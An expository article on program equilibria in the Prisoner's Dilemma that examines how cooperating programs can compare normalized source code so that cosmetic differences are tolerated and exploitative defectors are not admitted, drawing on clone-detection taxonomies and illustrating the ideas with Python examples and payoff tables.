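# Normal forms of source code as a way for cooperating programs to tolerate cosmetic differences

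## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other programs' source code and then outputs an action. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence study these games because access to an opponent's code can make cooperation stable where ordinary players would have no reason to cooperate. The simplest program with this effect cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. One extra space or renamed variable in the opponent's code therefore makes it defect. A possible repair is to convert both programs to a standard text, called a normal form, and compare the results. A weak conversion procedure removes little more than differences in spacing, while a badly chosen one can give an exploitative program the same normal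 form as a cooperative one.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Each cell of the table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
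|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row plays D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, follows the political scientist Robert Axelrod in calling this the canonical version. Grim (1997) describes the same four values as traditional.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for Column. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, which from highest to lowest are: defecting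 alone (5), mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1) and cooperating alone (0). Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

### Submitting programs instead of choices

In the program game version, player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 submits a program p₂. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs its player's move. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) writes player 1's payoff as u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is the payoff function from the table. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

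The programs have to halt, because otherwise they produce no moves to score. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, guarantees this by using a simple programming language without loops. Oesterheld also allows a program that never halts to count as defecting by default.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that such games could model AI agents, smart contracts or institutions that are transparent to one another. Agents built on large language models play these games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), submitting their strategies as Python programs that each receive the opponent's source code as input.

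The cooperative program takes five lines of Python-like code. The input `me` is the program's own text and `opp` is the opponent's.

```python
def play(me, opp):
    if opp == me:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

An exact-match cooperator is a program that cooperates only with programs identical to itself. Much of the literature calls it CliqueBot, a name that comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) and refers to the clique of identical programs.

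Two copies of the text above, A, form a program equilibrium because neither player gains by switching to another text. If both players submit A, the texts match, so each copy returns C and both players get 3. If one player switches to any other text B, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy of A returns D. B then earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so the player who switched loses at least 2 points.

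The dominance argument fails here because it assumes that Column's move stays fixed when Row's changes. In the program game, changing Row's text can change what Column's program does. Exchanging source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium, but it doesn't remove mutual defection. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that always defects.

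An exact-match cooperator is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back. However, neither argument depends on what B does. Program A defects against a program that differs from it by one space, just as it defects against one written to cheat it.

### Where the idea came from

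Several people found the exact-match cooperator independently. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the game theorist K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers (integers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. Howard imagined a tournament in which every program receives its opponent's program as data. A program could simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, the two simulations call each other forever. Howard's strategy, named MIRROR, avoids this regress by comparing the two programs' texts without running the opponent. As the paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had already established the result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, and added a note acknowledging it.

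Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and developed a general theory of it. The theory starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's setting, the players write in an agreed programming language, and the test `IF P1 = P2` compares their programs as files. The same kind of test works in any game, not only the Prisoner's Dilemma. It can support any payoffs that the players can reach and that give each of them at least the minimum the others can hold them to. Each player's program compares every other player's text with its own. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the agreed outcome, and if player i's text differs, it plays its part in holding player i to that minimum. All of these equilibria require the files to be identical, so they are as sensitive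 to a stray space as the five-line program is.

### How a program obtains its own text

The five-line program needs its own source code to make the comparison. The simplest way to provide it is as an input, here the parameter `me`. Oesterheld generally assumes this kind of access but points out that it isn't necessary, because a program can reconstruct its own text. A quine is a program that reproduces its own source code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows more generally that programs can be written to use their own source code.

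Howard's version shows how this works without an infinite nesting of copies inside copies. The text has two parts. The first part is a set of instructions, and the second is those same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions amount to two checks on the opponent's text:

1. Its first part must equal the words in quotation marks.
2. The remainder must consist of those words again, this time inside quotation marks.

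If both checks succeed, the opponent's text is identical to the program's own. The program compares both halves of that text with the same quoted passage, so it doesn't need to store a complete copy of itself.

Howard also wrote this out in BASIC, in 37 numbered lines. The first eighteen lines hold the instructions, the next eighteen repeat them as strings in DATA statements, and the last is END. The program goes through its stored strings twice, comparing them with the opponent's instruction lines on the first pass and with the opponent's DATA lines on the second. At the first difference it prints "Different Program" and stops.

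### What a few extra spaces do

Howard immediately saw a weakness. If someone copies the BASIC program, inserts some spaces in one of its lines, and alters the matching DATA statement, the new program still recognizes itself, but it and the original do not recognize each other. A population of such programs splits into types that, in Howard's words, "cooperate within a type but not across types", even though the types differ only minutely.

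Without the change to the DATA statement, the edited program would still compare its opponents with the original text. It would therefore defect against its own copies and cooperate with the original, which would defect against it, so it would score 0.

A version of Howard's tournament shows how the split lowers scores. Ten programs each play the other nine once. Five always defect and five are identical copies of MIRROR. With Howard's own payoffs (3, 2, 1 and 0), each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR program scores 13. With the payoffs in the table above, the scores are 9 and 17. If three of the MIRROR programs use one spacing and two use another, the table's payoffs give the three 13 each and the two 11 each. If all five use different spacing, each scores 9, the same as the programs that always defect.

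Spacing is the smallest difference that can prevent cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe someone "from a different community" writing a slightly different CliqueBot, so the two programs defect on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python. Tennenholtz's agreed language rules out that mismatch, but the players can still choose their own names, layout and order of statements. Barasz and colleagues compare an ecology of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

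The equilibrium proof still holds, but it shows only that two identical texts are stable once both players have submitted them, not how the players could arrive at the same text. Every respaced version of A forms a cooperative equilibrium with itself, so there are infinitely many such equilibria, all giving each player 3, and each player has to guess which version the other will pick. If they pick different versions, they get 1 each. Either could have gained by copying the other's text, but if both had done so, they would have swapped texts and still failed to match.

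Howard called it "a genuine problem" to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation, and proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues consider another fix, in which the program carries a list of acceptable source codes, or a schema that describes them, and cooperates with anything that matches. The author must include only programs that would cooperate back. Barasz and colleagues find this brittle and opaque, because the set of cooperators is fixed in advance and the program works out nothing for itself. Their criticism is fair if the goal is a program that can judge any opponent, but weaker if the goal is only to stop differences in spacing and variable names from deciding the outcome.

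### Program texts and the programs they denote

The extra-spaces example feels like a mistake because the two texts seem to be the same program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, make this precise by separating a program text (a string of characters) from the program strategy it denotes (a function). Many texts can denote the same function, which takes the texts of all the players, including the program's own, and returns an action.

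Let T be the five-line program and T′ the same program with an extra space. Both compute the same function f(me, opp), which returns C if its two inputs are equal and D otherwise. When T plays against itself, the computer evaluates f(T, T) and gets C. When T′ plays against T, it evaluates f(T′, T) and gets D, because the extra space makes the inputs differ.

This affects how to define a harmless difference. A LessWrong user, cousin_it, noticed in *loebian cooperation version 2* that defining a minor change as one that preserves a program's behavior against every opponent fails for programs that recognize themselves. The original cooperates with the original text and the respaced copy does not, so the extra space is not minor, and the exact-match cooperator counts as perfectly stable under minor changes. Treating the program's own text as an input, as van der Hoek and colleagues do, removes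 the difficulty. A difference between two texts is then cosmetic if it changes no action either program takes against any opponent, provided that both programs receive the same text as `me`. Howard's spaces are cosmetic under this definition when the program receives its own text from outside.

Ideally, a program would cooperate if its opponent's source code computes the same function as its own. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe such a program but reject it as unrealistic, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. They instead use a simplified strategy language in which programs can check statements about each other's behavior. Other researchers also abandoned comparing source code. Barasz and colleagues use programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with a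 small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move.

Normal forms keep the comparison of texts and change what goes into it. Let N be a procedure that always halts and turns a program text into a standard text. The cooperative program becomes:

```python
def play(me, opp):
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

If N deletes extra spaces, two copies of this program that differ only in spacing have the same normal form, and both return C. The test still just compares two strings, without proof search or simulation of the opponent. It is safe only if N never gives a program that would defect the same normal form as one that would cooperate.

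## Cooperating when normal forms match

A normalizer N groups program texts that have the same normal form. A normalizing cooperator cooperates if N(opp) equals N(me), so it cooperates with every text in its own group and defects against all others. Its safety depends on which texts N puts in that group, and its usefulness on how many of its harmless variants the group includes.

### Soundness, completeness and idempotence

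Two texts p and q are equivalent under N if N(p) = N(q). This relation puts each program text in exactly one equivalence class. A rule such as "at least 90% similar" doesn't produce such classes, because p can be 90% similar to q, and q to r, while p and r are less than 90% similar. If N returns every text unchanged, each class holds a single text, and the normalizing cooperator is an exact-match cooperator.

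Two programs behave alike if they compute the same function of `me` and `opp`. N is sound if programs with the same normal form always behave alike, and complete if programs that behave alike always have the same normal form.

| What N does | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the text unchanged | Yes | No |
| Replaces every quoted string with the letter S | No | No |
| Returns the same text for every program | No | Yes |

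In an ordinary programming language no normalizer is both, since it would decide whether any two programs compute the same function.

N is idempotent if N(N(p)) = N(p) for every program p, so normalizing a text a second time changes nothing. An idempotent N is sound exactly when every program behaves like its normal form. If N is sound, p and N(p) behave alike because they have the same normal form. Conversely, if every program behaves like its normal form and N(p) = N(q), then p behaves like N(p), which is the same text as N(q), which behaves like q. Someone writing a normalizer can therefore check separately that each rewriting step preserves behavior, without comparing pairs of programs.

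Idempotence makes sense only if the normal form is itself a program. Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, use lists and graphs to illustrate the difference between a normal form and a summary that only allows comparison. One can check whether two lists contain the same set of numbers by sorting both and comparing the results, which are still lists. To check whether two graphs have the same eigenvalues, one can compare their characteristic polynomials, but a polynomial is not a graph. A summary like the polynomial would be enough to compare two programs, but a computer couldn't run it in their place.

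Any equivalence relation that an algorithm can decide has a normalizer. Gao and Gerdes (2010) show in *Computably Enumerable Equivalence Relations* that when a relation on the natural numbers is decidable, so is the set containing the least member of each class. For program texts, N can go through all texts from shortest to longest, alphabetically within each length, and return the first one equivalent to p. The search halts at p if not before, because p is equivalent to itself.

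There are more than 10^158 texts of 80 printable characters, too many to search, so a practical normalizer has to construct the normal form directly. A fast way to compare programs doesn't guarantee a fast way to construct their normal forms. Fortnow and Grochow prove that if every equivalence relation with a quickly computable summary also had a quickly computable normal form, a fast probabilistic algorithm could factor integers.

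### The program and its class

Here is a complete normalizing cooperator with a very weak N, which deletes spaces at the ends of lines:

```python
def N(text):
    lines = text.split("\n")
    return "\n".join(line.rstrip(" ") for line in lines)

def play(me, opp):
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

Call this text P, and let E be its class, the set of all texts with the same normal form as P. Trailing spaces have no effect on a Python program unless they are inside a multi-line string, and P has no such string. E therefore consists of P and infinitely many copies with extra trailing spaces, all of which compute the same function.

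### Why any two members form an equilibrium

If every member of E cooperates with every member of E and defects against every text outside E, then any two members, p and q, form a program equilibrium. The proof below uses the earlier payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0).

Let player 1 submit p and player 2 submit q. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. Now let player 1 switch to another text p′ while player 2 keeps q.

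1. If p′ is in E, then p′ and q still cooperate with each other, and player 1 still gets 3.
2. If p′ is outside E, then q defects. Player 1 gets 1 if p′ defects and 0 if it cooperates.

Player 1 can't get more than 3 in either case, and by the same argument, neither can player 2. Tennenholtz's proof for the exact-match cooperator is the special case in which E has only one member, so the text never actually changes in case 1.

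If N is sound, the assumption about E holds, so every member T computes the same function as P, which returns C exactly when N(opp) = N(me). When T plays, `me` is T, and N(T) = N(P), so T cooperates with exactly the members of E. The proof requires N to be sound only on E, because P defects against all programs outside E, including any that N wrongly merges with each other.

The proof doesn't use completeness. If a program behaves like P but has a different normal form, the two programs defect against each other and each player gets 1. They lose the gains from cooperation, but neither can exploit the other. This is a reason to prefer a normalizer that merges too little over one that merges too much.

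The same substitution works in Tennenholtz's general theorem, where each program compares player i's text with its own and punishes player i for any difference. If the programs compare normal forms instead, and N is sound, a player who switches to another text with the same normal form changes nobody's move. If the new text has a different normal form, the other players hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce.

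### How one defecting member breaks it

Suppose N also replaces every quoted string with the letter S. The last four lines of P then have the same normal form as these:

```python
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return "D"
    else:
        return "D"
```

Let Z be the program that ends this way and is otherwise identical to P. Z always defects, but it is now in P's class. When P meets Z, the normal forms match, so P cooperates and gets 0 while Z gets 5. Two copies of P are therefore no longer in equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to Z. A single text like Z is enough to make Case 1 of the proof fail, however many harmless variants the class also contains. If both players switch, they get 1 each.

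Howard discusses a biological parallel, the "green-beard effect", in which a single gene would give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and make them altruistic toward anyone else with the label. A mutant with the beard but not the altruism can exploit them. Howard points out that an exact-match program is safe from such mutants because its label is its entire source code, the equivalent of the whole gene. A normal form keeps only part of the source code, so a program that compares normal forms is safe only if N discards nothing that affects a program's moves.

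Howard proposed comparing only the subroutines that two programs use for the Prisoner's Dilemma. This works only if the code left out of the comparison can't change a program's move. Otherwise, a program could have a matching subroutine and still defect. The programs may differ in everything else, and may even keep records of earlier games, as long as they don't consult those records when they play.

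*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where such hiding is always possible. In its model, a fixed map turns each submitted program into a belief about it, which is a probability distribution over programs, and the opponent's program receives only that belief. For example, a referee might pass on normal forms but run the original programs. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, they can substitute a program that takes that action when it receives that belief and looks the same to the opponent. The paper proves that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria of the program game in which neither player randomizes give exactly the outcomes of the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma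 this leaves only mutual defection, even though each program can read the opponent's normal form.

The condition requires every class to contain at least as many programs as there are actions, so exact text comparison, which puts each program in its own class, never satisfies it. A normalizer with one bad class does less harm than the theorem's worst case, but if that class contains the cooperators, the players still lose the same cooperative equilibrium.

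### Nakayama's kinship-recognizing program

Nakayama (2000), in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied programs that cooperate with a whole class of relatives. Howard's observation that exact-match programs defect against each other when their texts differ slightly motivated the study. Nakayama describes this defection as a kind of inefficiency.

In this setting, every program has a number, called its index, and its only input is the opponent's index. φₓ is the function that program x computes, so φₓ(y) is x's move against y, either c or d.

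Since no algorithm can recognize every program that computes the same function as a given program, Nakayama defines a smaller set of related programs. They are made by appending any number of instructions from a finite set M to the end of a program e. The instructions in M are redundant, meaning they have no influence on the rest of a program. If M contains two instructions, appending one gives two possible programs, appending two gives four, and appending three gives eight. Two programs x and y are kin, written R\*(x, y), if both can be made this way from a common predecessor, where each program also counts as its own predecessor.

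An algorithm can decide whether two programs are kin. A predecessor never has a larger index than the programs made from it, so there are finitely many candidates to check. Removing the redundant instructions from the end of a program leaves its ancestor. Programs that are kin share the same ancestor, which has the lowest index among them. The ancestor is therefore a normal form, the same one the least-member construction would choose. If M is empty, every program is kin only to itself.

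A program x is kinship-recognizing if, for every y:

- φₓ(y) = c if R\*(x, y)
- φₓ(y) = d if not R\*(x, y)

The definition is circular, since x has to compare its opponent with x, but Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that such a program exists. For every computable function f(e, y), there is a program e with φₑ(y) = f(e, y) for all y. Let h(x, y) be c if x and y are kin and d otherwise. Kinship is decidable, so h is computable, and the theorem gives an x with φₓ(y) = h(x, y) for all y.

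This argument does not depend on padding, so it works for any decidable equivalence relation. Nakayama later showed in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that it works for any decidable relation, but warned that the cooperation may not be mutual. If a relation puts a cooperator and a defector in the same class, the recursion theorem still gives a program that cooperates with the whole class, including the defector.

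Padding avoids this problem because it is sound. If x is kinship-recognizing and y is its kin, then y computes the same function as x and has the same kin, so y is kinship-recognizing too. The later paper attributes this to kinship being an equivalence relation, but the proof also needs the fact that kin compute the same function. Nakayama shows that any two members of such a class form a Nash equilibrium. He also shows that the class resists invasion, because an outsider gets at most 1 against a member, while members get 3 against one another.

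#### What no program can recognize

Two kinship-recognizing programs from different classes defect against each other. For any decidable equivalence relation R, no program cooperates with all kinship-recognizing programs under R and only those. The set K(R) of these programs is undecidable by Nakayama's impossibility result, and a program that cooperated with exactly its members would decide membership in it.

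The paper derives this from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial property of the function a program computes. The derivation has a gap, because being kinship-recognizing isn't a property of the function alone. Nakayama proves elsewhere in the same paper that for every kinship-recognizing program x there is a program z that computes the same function but isn't kin to x. This z cooperates with x and its kin, all of which defect against it, and it defects against its own copies. It therefore isn't kinship-recognizing, although its function is the same as x's. (Howard's BASIC program, respaced without the matching change to its DATA statement, is a z of this sort.)

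The recursion theorem gives a proof without the gap. Suppose an algorithm could decide membership in K(R). Then, by the theorem, there would be a program x that first runs the algorithm on x's own source code. If the answer is yes, x defects against everyone. If the answer is no, x cooperates with y exactly when R(x, y) holds. A yes would be wrong, because a kinship-recognizing program cooperates with itself and x would not. A no would also be wrong, because x would then meet the definition. Hence the algorithm can't exist.

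Nakayama calls the kinship-recognizing program one of the logically maximal extensions of the exact-match program. That seems too strong, since adding another redundant instruction to M can make the classes larger and leaves them just as safe. More generally, no sound normalizer for an ordinary programming language is the best possible. Because it can't be complete, there are always two programs that behave alike but have different normal forms, and a slightly stronger normalizer can replace one of those forms with the other. A designer therefore has to decide when tolerating more variation is no longer worth the extra code.

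### Putting N inside each program

The program P contains its own normalizer, N, so it needs no trusted third party, and each author can inspect the normalizer their program relies on. However, the code for N is part of the text being compared.

Suppose one author writes N with `rstrip`, as above, and another writes a loop that removes the same spaces one at a time. Their normalizers compute the same function, but the submitted texts differ by more than spaces at the ends of lines, so each program finds a difference and defects.

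One author can't fix this alone by choosing a stronger normalizer. If Row's N removes only trailing spaces and Column's N also standardizes variable names, their programs contain different code for N. Row's program detects that difference and defects. Column's program does the same unless its N is strong enough to reduce both versions of N to the same form. Stronger normalizers also tend to be longer, so two authors are more likely to write them differently. The C++ and Python agents in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* would each need a normalizer that reads both languages, but one normalizer would be written in C++ and the other in Python.

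The players can avoid most of this if their agreed language includes N as a built-in command, much as Tennenholtz's language includes a command for comparing files. Each author can then write `N(opp) == N(me)` without including the code for N in the submitted program. The computer still runs the original programs, so a defector with the same normal form as the cooperators remains as dangerous as before.

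### Putting N in the referee

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to a shared computer. It runs them to determine each player's move, though it need not have the authority to carry the moves out. Such a computer could act as a referee that normalizes every program before running it:

```python
def referee(p1, p2):
    n1 = N(p1)
    n2 = N(p2)
    move1 = run(n1, me=n1, opp=n2)
    move2 = run(n2, me=n2, opp=n1)
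    return move1, move2
```

The referee runs only normal forms and passes only normal forms as input, so the players no longer need to include N in their programs. They can submit the five-line exact-match cooperator, because its test `opp == me` now compares normal forms.

If two submissions have the same normal form n, the referee runs n twice with the same inputs, so both players make the same move unless n uses randomness. This holds whether or not N is sound. A defector can't exploit cooperators by having the same normal form as them, because the referee discards its original text and runs n.

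This simplifies the equilibrium proof. Let n be an exact-match cooperator that is already in normal form, and let both players submit texts that normalize to n. If one player switches to another text with the same normal form, the referee runs the same two programs as before, and both players still get 3. If the new text has a different normal form, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

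An unsound N can still harm the players in a different way, because the referee may run a program that doesn't do what its author intended. With the normalizer that replaces quoted strings, the referee would receive `return S` and couldn't tell whether S stood for cooperation or defection. The referee therefore needs a normal form it can run. Authors who want their programs to behave as written also need N to preserve behavior, which for an idempotent N is equivalent to soundness.

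Even a sound N changes the game slightly, because programs can no longer read their opponents' original source. Two players couldn't, for example, use a double space as a secret signal. Programs that store a quoted copy of themselves can also fail to recognize their own copies. For example, a version of Howard's BASIC program might have an extra space in one instruction and in the matching DATA statement. A conservative N removes the space from the instruction but leaves the quoted data alone, since changing data can change behavior. The normalized program then compares its opponent's normalized instruction with a quotation that still has the space, so it defects against its own copy. An author can prevent this by writing the program in normal form or by using `me` instead of a stored quotation.

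### A worked example with 24 versions

Suppose two authors want to submit the same cooperative program but can't coordinate on its exact text. Each chooses one of 3 layouts, one of 4 sets of variable names and one of 2 branch orders. In one branch order, the program tests for a match and lists cooperation first. In the other, it tests for a mismatch and lists defection first. These choices give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 versions. Each author picks every option with equal probability, independently of the other.

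If k versions remain distinct after normalization, the authors' programs match with probability 1/k. The authors get 3 each if their programs match and 1 each if they don't, so each author's expected payoff is 3/k + (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 2/k.

| Differences that N removes | Distinct versions left | Chance of a match | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1/24 | 1.08 |
| Layout | 8 | 1/8 | 1.25 |
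| Layout and names | 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Layout, names and branch order | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

Removing the layout differences triples the chance of a match but adds only 0.17 to the expected payoff. Removing the differences in branch order last adds a full point, although there are only two possible orders. If N removed them first, that step would raise the payoff only from 1.08 to 1.17. The value of each improvement depends on what variation is left, so a normalizer that misses one common difference can lose much of the benefit of removing the others.

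Real authors don't choose uniformly. If 80% of them use one layout and 10% use each of the other two, two authors share a layout with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 instead of 1/3. The expected payoff without normalization then rises from 1.08 to about 1.17. This is still far below 3 because names and branch order also vary.

The table also assumes that the referee applies N or that the language supplies it. If each author has to include N and picks one of two equally likely ways of writing it that N can't reduce to the same form, every probability in the table halves. Removing all three other differences would then give an expected payoff of 2 instead of 3.

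## The four types of code clone and which of them are safe to accept

Software engineers call similar pieces of code "clones" and sort them into four types, depending on whether the pieces differ in layout, in names and values, in whole statements, or in everything except what they compute. The types give someone writing a normalizer a list of differences to consider removing. As a rule for cooperating, type 1 is nearly safe, but types 2 and 3 admit programs that defect. Type 4 comes closest to what a cooperator should accept, but no algorithm can recognize it in general.

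### A taxonomy for finding copied code

Programmers often copy a piece of code and adapt it. If the original has a bug, the copies usually have it too, and clone detectors are tools for finding every copy that needs the fix. *The Development of a Software Clone Detector* (Davey, Barson and colleagues, 1995) describes one built for telecommunications software. It cites unofficial surveys suggesting that 25% to 30% of the modules in large, long-running projects may be clones. It already divides clones into four types. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) traces the original definitions of types 3 and 4 to a 1993 paper by Carter and colleagues.

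The usual definitions of types 1 to 3 come from a contest between six clone detectors, described in *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools* (Bellon, Koschke and colleagues, 2007). The detectors were run on eight C and Java programs with a combined length of almost 850,000 lines. The participants agreed to look for similar text, and the paper includes the warning that two such fragments "may or may not be equivalent semantically". The participants left out clones that are alike only in what they do, because no algorithm can detect these in general. *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) lists those as type 4.

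Finding clones helps a maintenance programmer even when the clones do different things. Roy and Cordy's survey shows two methods from Java's standard library, `getSoLinger` and `getSoTimeout`, which are almost identical but read different network settings and return different default values. Neither could replace the other, but someone who finds a mistake in one should check the other.

A maintenance programmer can also tolerate some wrong matches, because a person reads each candidate before changing any code. *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection* (Roy and Cordy, 2018) reports that Bellon spent about 77 hours checking 6,528 candidates from the contest, or 42 seconds each, and accepted about two thirds of them. A normalizing cooperator has no second check, so a defector can exploit a single wrong match.

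### One variant of each type

Suppose the language supplies N as a built-in command. The normalizing cooperator is then five lines long:

```python
def play(me, opp):
    if N(opp) == N(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

**Type 1** clones are identical except for whitespace, layout and comments.

```python
def play(me, opp):
    # Compare the normal forms
    if N(opp)==N(me):
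        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

**Type 2** clones have the same structure but may also differ in names, data types or literals (values written directly into the code, such as `"C"`). This variant renames the two parameters.

```python
def play(mine, theirs):
    if N(theirs) == N(mine):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

**Type 3** clones have some statements added, removed or changed. This variant stores the result of the comparison before using it.

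```python
def play(me, opp):
    same = N(opp) == N(me)
    if same:
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

**Type 4** clones perform the same computation with different syntax. Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, and it indexes strings from 0, so this variant picks `"C"` if the normal forms match and `"D"` if they don't.

```python
def play(me, opp):
    return "DC"[N(opp) == N(me)]
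```

All four variants compute the same function as the original, so N could safely give all five programs the same normal form. But a rule that accepts a whole type also accepts the other programs in it.

### Type 1 is nearly safe

A C or Java compiler discards comments and most whitespace, so two texts that differ only in these usually compile to the same program. Bellon and colleagues relied on this when they prepared the programs for their main contest. They deleted all empty lines and moved each brace that stood on its own line to the line above, so that the detectors would report the same start and end for a clone.

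*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) points out that some whitespace is part of Python's syntax. If `return "D"` is indented under an `if`, it runs only when the condition is true, but if it is aligned with the `if`, it runs whenever the program reaches it. A space inside quotation marks also matters in most languages, because `"C "` is a different string from `"C"`. Type 1 clones are therefore safe to accept if the normalizer uses the language's grammar to decide which whitespace to remove.

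### Type 2 and the problem of literals

Researchers define type 2 in different ways. Bellon and colleagues allow changes only to the names of variables, types and functions. Roy and Cordy's survey also allows changes to literals. Its example of a type 2 clone turns `d = d + 1` into `x = x + 5`, which has the same structure but computes a different number.

Svajlenko and Roy describe a simple way to detect type 2 clones under the broader definition. The tool replaces every name with one placeholder and every literal with another, then looks for identical results. The normalizing cooperator becomes:

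```python
def ID(ID, ID):
    if ID(ID) == ID(ID):
        return LIT
    else:
        return LIT
```

The game has two moves, so there are four ways to fill the two `LIT` positions. All four programs have this normal form, and the cooperator cooperates with all of them.

| Program | Move if the forms match | Move otherwise | Its payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing cooperator | C | D | 3 | 3 |
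| Always cooperates | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| Always defects | D | D | 5 | 0 |
| Mirror image | D | C | 5 | 0 |

Two of the four exploit the cooperator, so the equilibrium fails, as it did with the normalizer that replaced every quoted string with S.

#### Numbering the literals

A stricter rule takes into account which literals are the same. *On Finding Duplication and Near-Duplication in Large Software Systems* (Baker, 1995) presents a detector called dup, which matches two sections of code if a one-to-one substitution of names and constants turns one into the other. If one section has the same constant in two places, the constants in the corresponding places of the other section must also match each other.

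A normalizer can apply this rule to literals by numbering them in order of first appearance. In the cooperator, `"C"` becomes 1 and `"D"` becomes 2, so the two return statements contain 1 and 2. In the program that always defects, both contain 1. The two programs have different normal forms, so the cooperator defects against the defector.

The mirror image still passes the check. Its first literal is `"D"`, which becomes 1, and its second is `"C"`, which becomes 2, so its normal form is the same as the cooperator's. When the two meet, the cooperator plays C and the mirror image plays D. The mirror image also defects against its own copies, and it cooperates only with programs that have a different normal form.

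To remove matches between unrelated code, Baker made dup report a match only if the number of substitutions is at most half the number of lines. The mirror image needs two substitutions in five lines, so it would pass this filter too, although dup normally ignores sections this short. The cooperator's safety depends on what has changed, which the filter does not check.

Numbering is wrong for these literals because `"C"` and `"D"`, unlike a parameter's name, have meanings outside the program. The game assigns payoffs to the two literals, so swapping them changes the result. The simplest safe rule is to leave literals as they are, which also fits Bellon and colleagues' narrower definition of type 2.

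#### Names can be unsafe too

Keeping the literals doesn't make the rest of type 2 safe. This program differs from the cooperator only in using `len`, which counts the characters in a text, instead of N:

```python
def play(me, opp):
    if len(opp) == len(me):
        return "C"
    else:
        return "D"
```

If N replaces every name with a placeholder, this program has the same normal form as the cooperator. It is also four characters longer than the cooperator, so when it compares their lengths, it finds a difference and defects. The cooperator cooperates and gets 0.

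Requiring one-to-one substitution doesn't help, because the program replaces N with `len` in both places. Bellon and colleagues call clones that differ by such a substitution parameterized and treat them as a subset of type 2. They didn't separate them from other type 2 clones in the contest, partly because some tools didn't make the distinction. For a normalizer, even consistent renaming is safe only for bound names, which the program itself introduces.

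Placeholders hide other changes as well. In *Scenario-Based Comparison of Clone Detection Techniques*, Roy and Cordy (2008) take a C function that computes the sum and product of the numbers from 1 to n and edit it as a programmer might. One copy renames the variables and changes the call `foo(sum, prod)` to `foo(p, s)`, which passes the product before the sum. Another changes both variables from `float` to `int`. From n = 13, the product is too large for a 32-bit integer, but a `float` can still hold an approximate value.

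### Type 3 and similarity thresholds

The definition of type 3 sets no limit on how many statements can change. Many tools therefore calculate how similar two fragments are and report pairs above a minimum similarity. Researchers don't agree on the minimum, and people also disagree about individual cases. In an experiment mentioned in Roy and Cordy's survey, three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones a tool had found.

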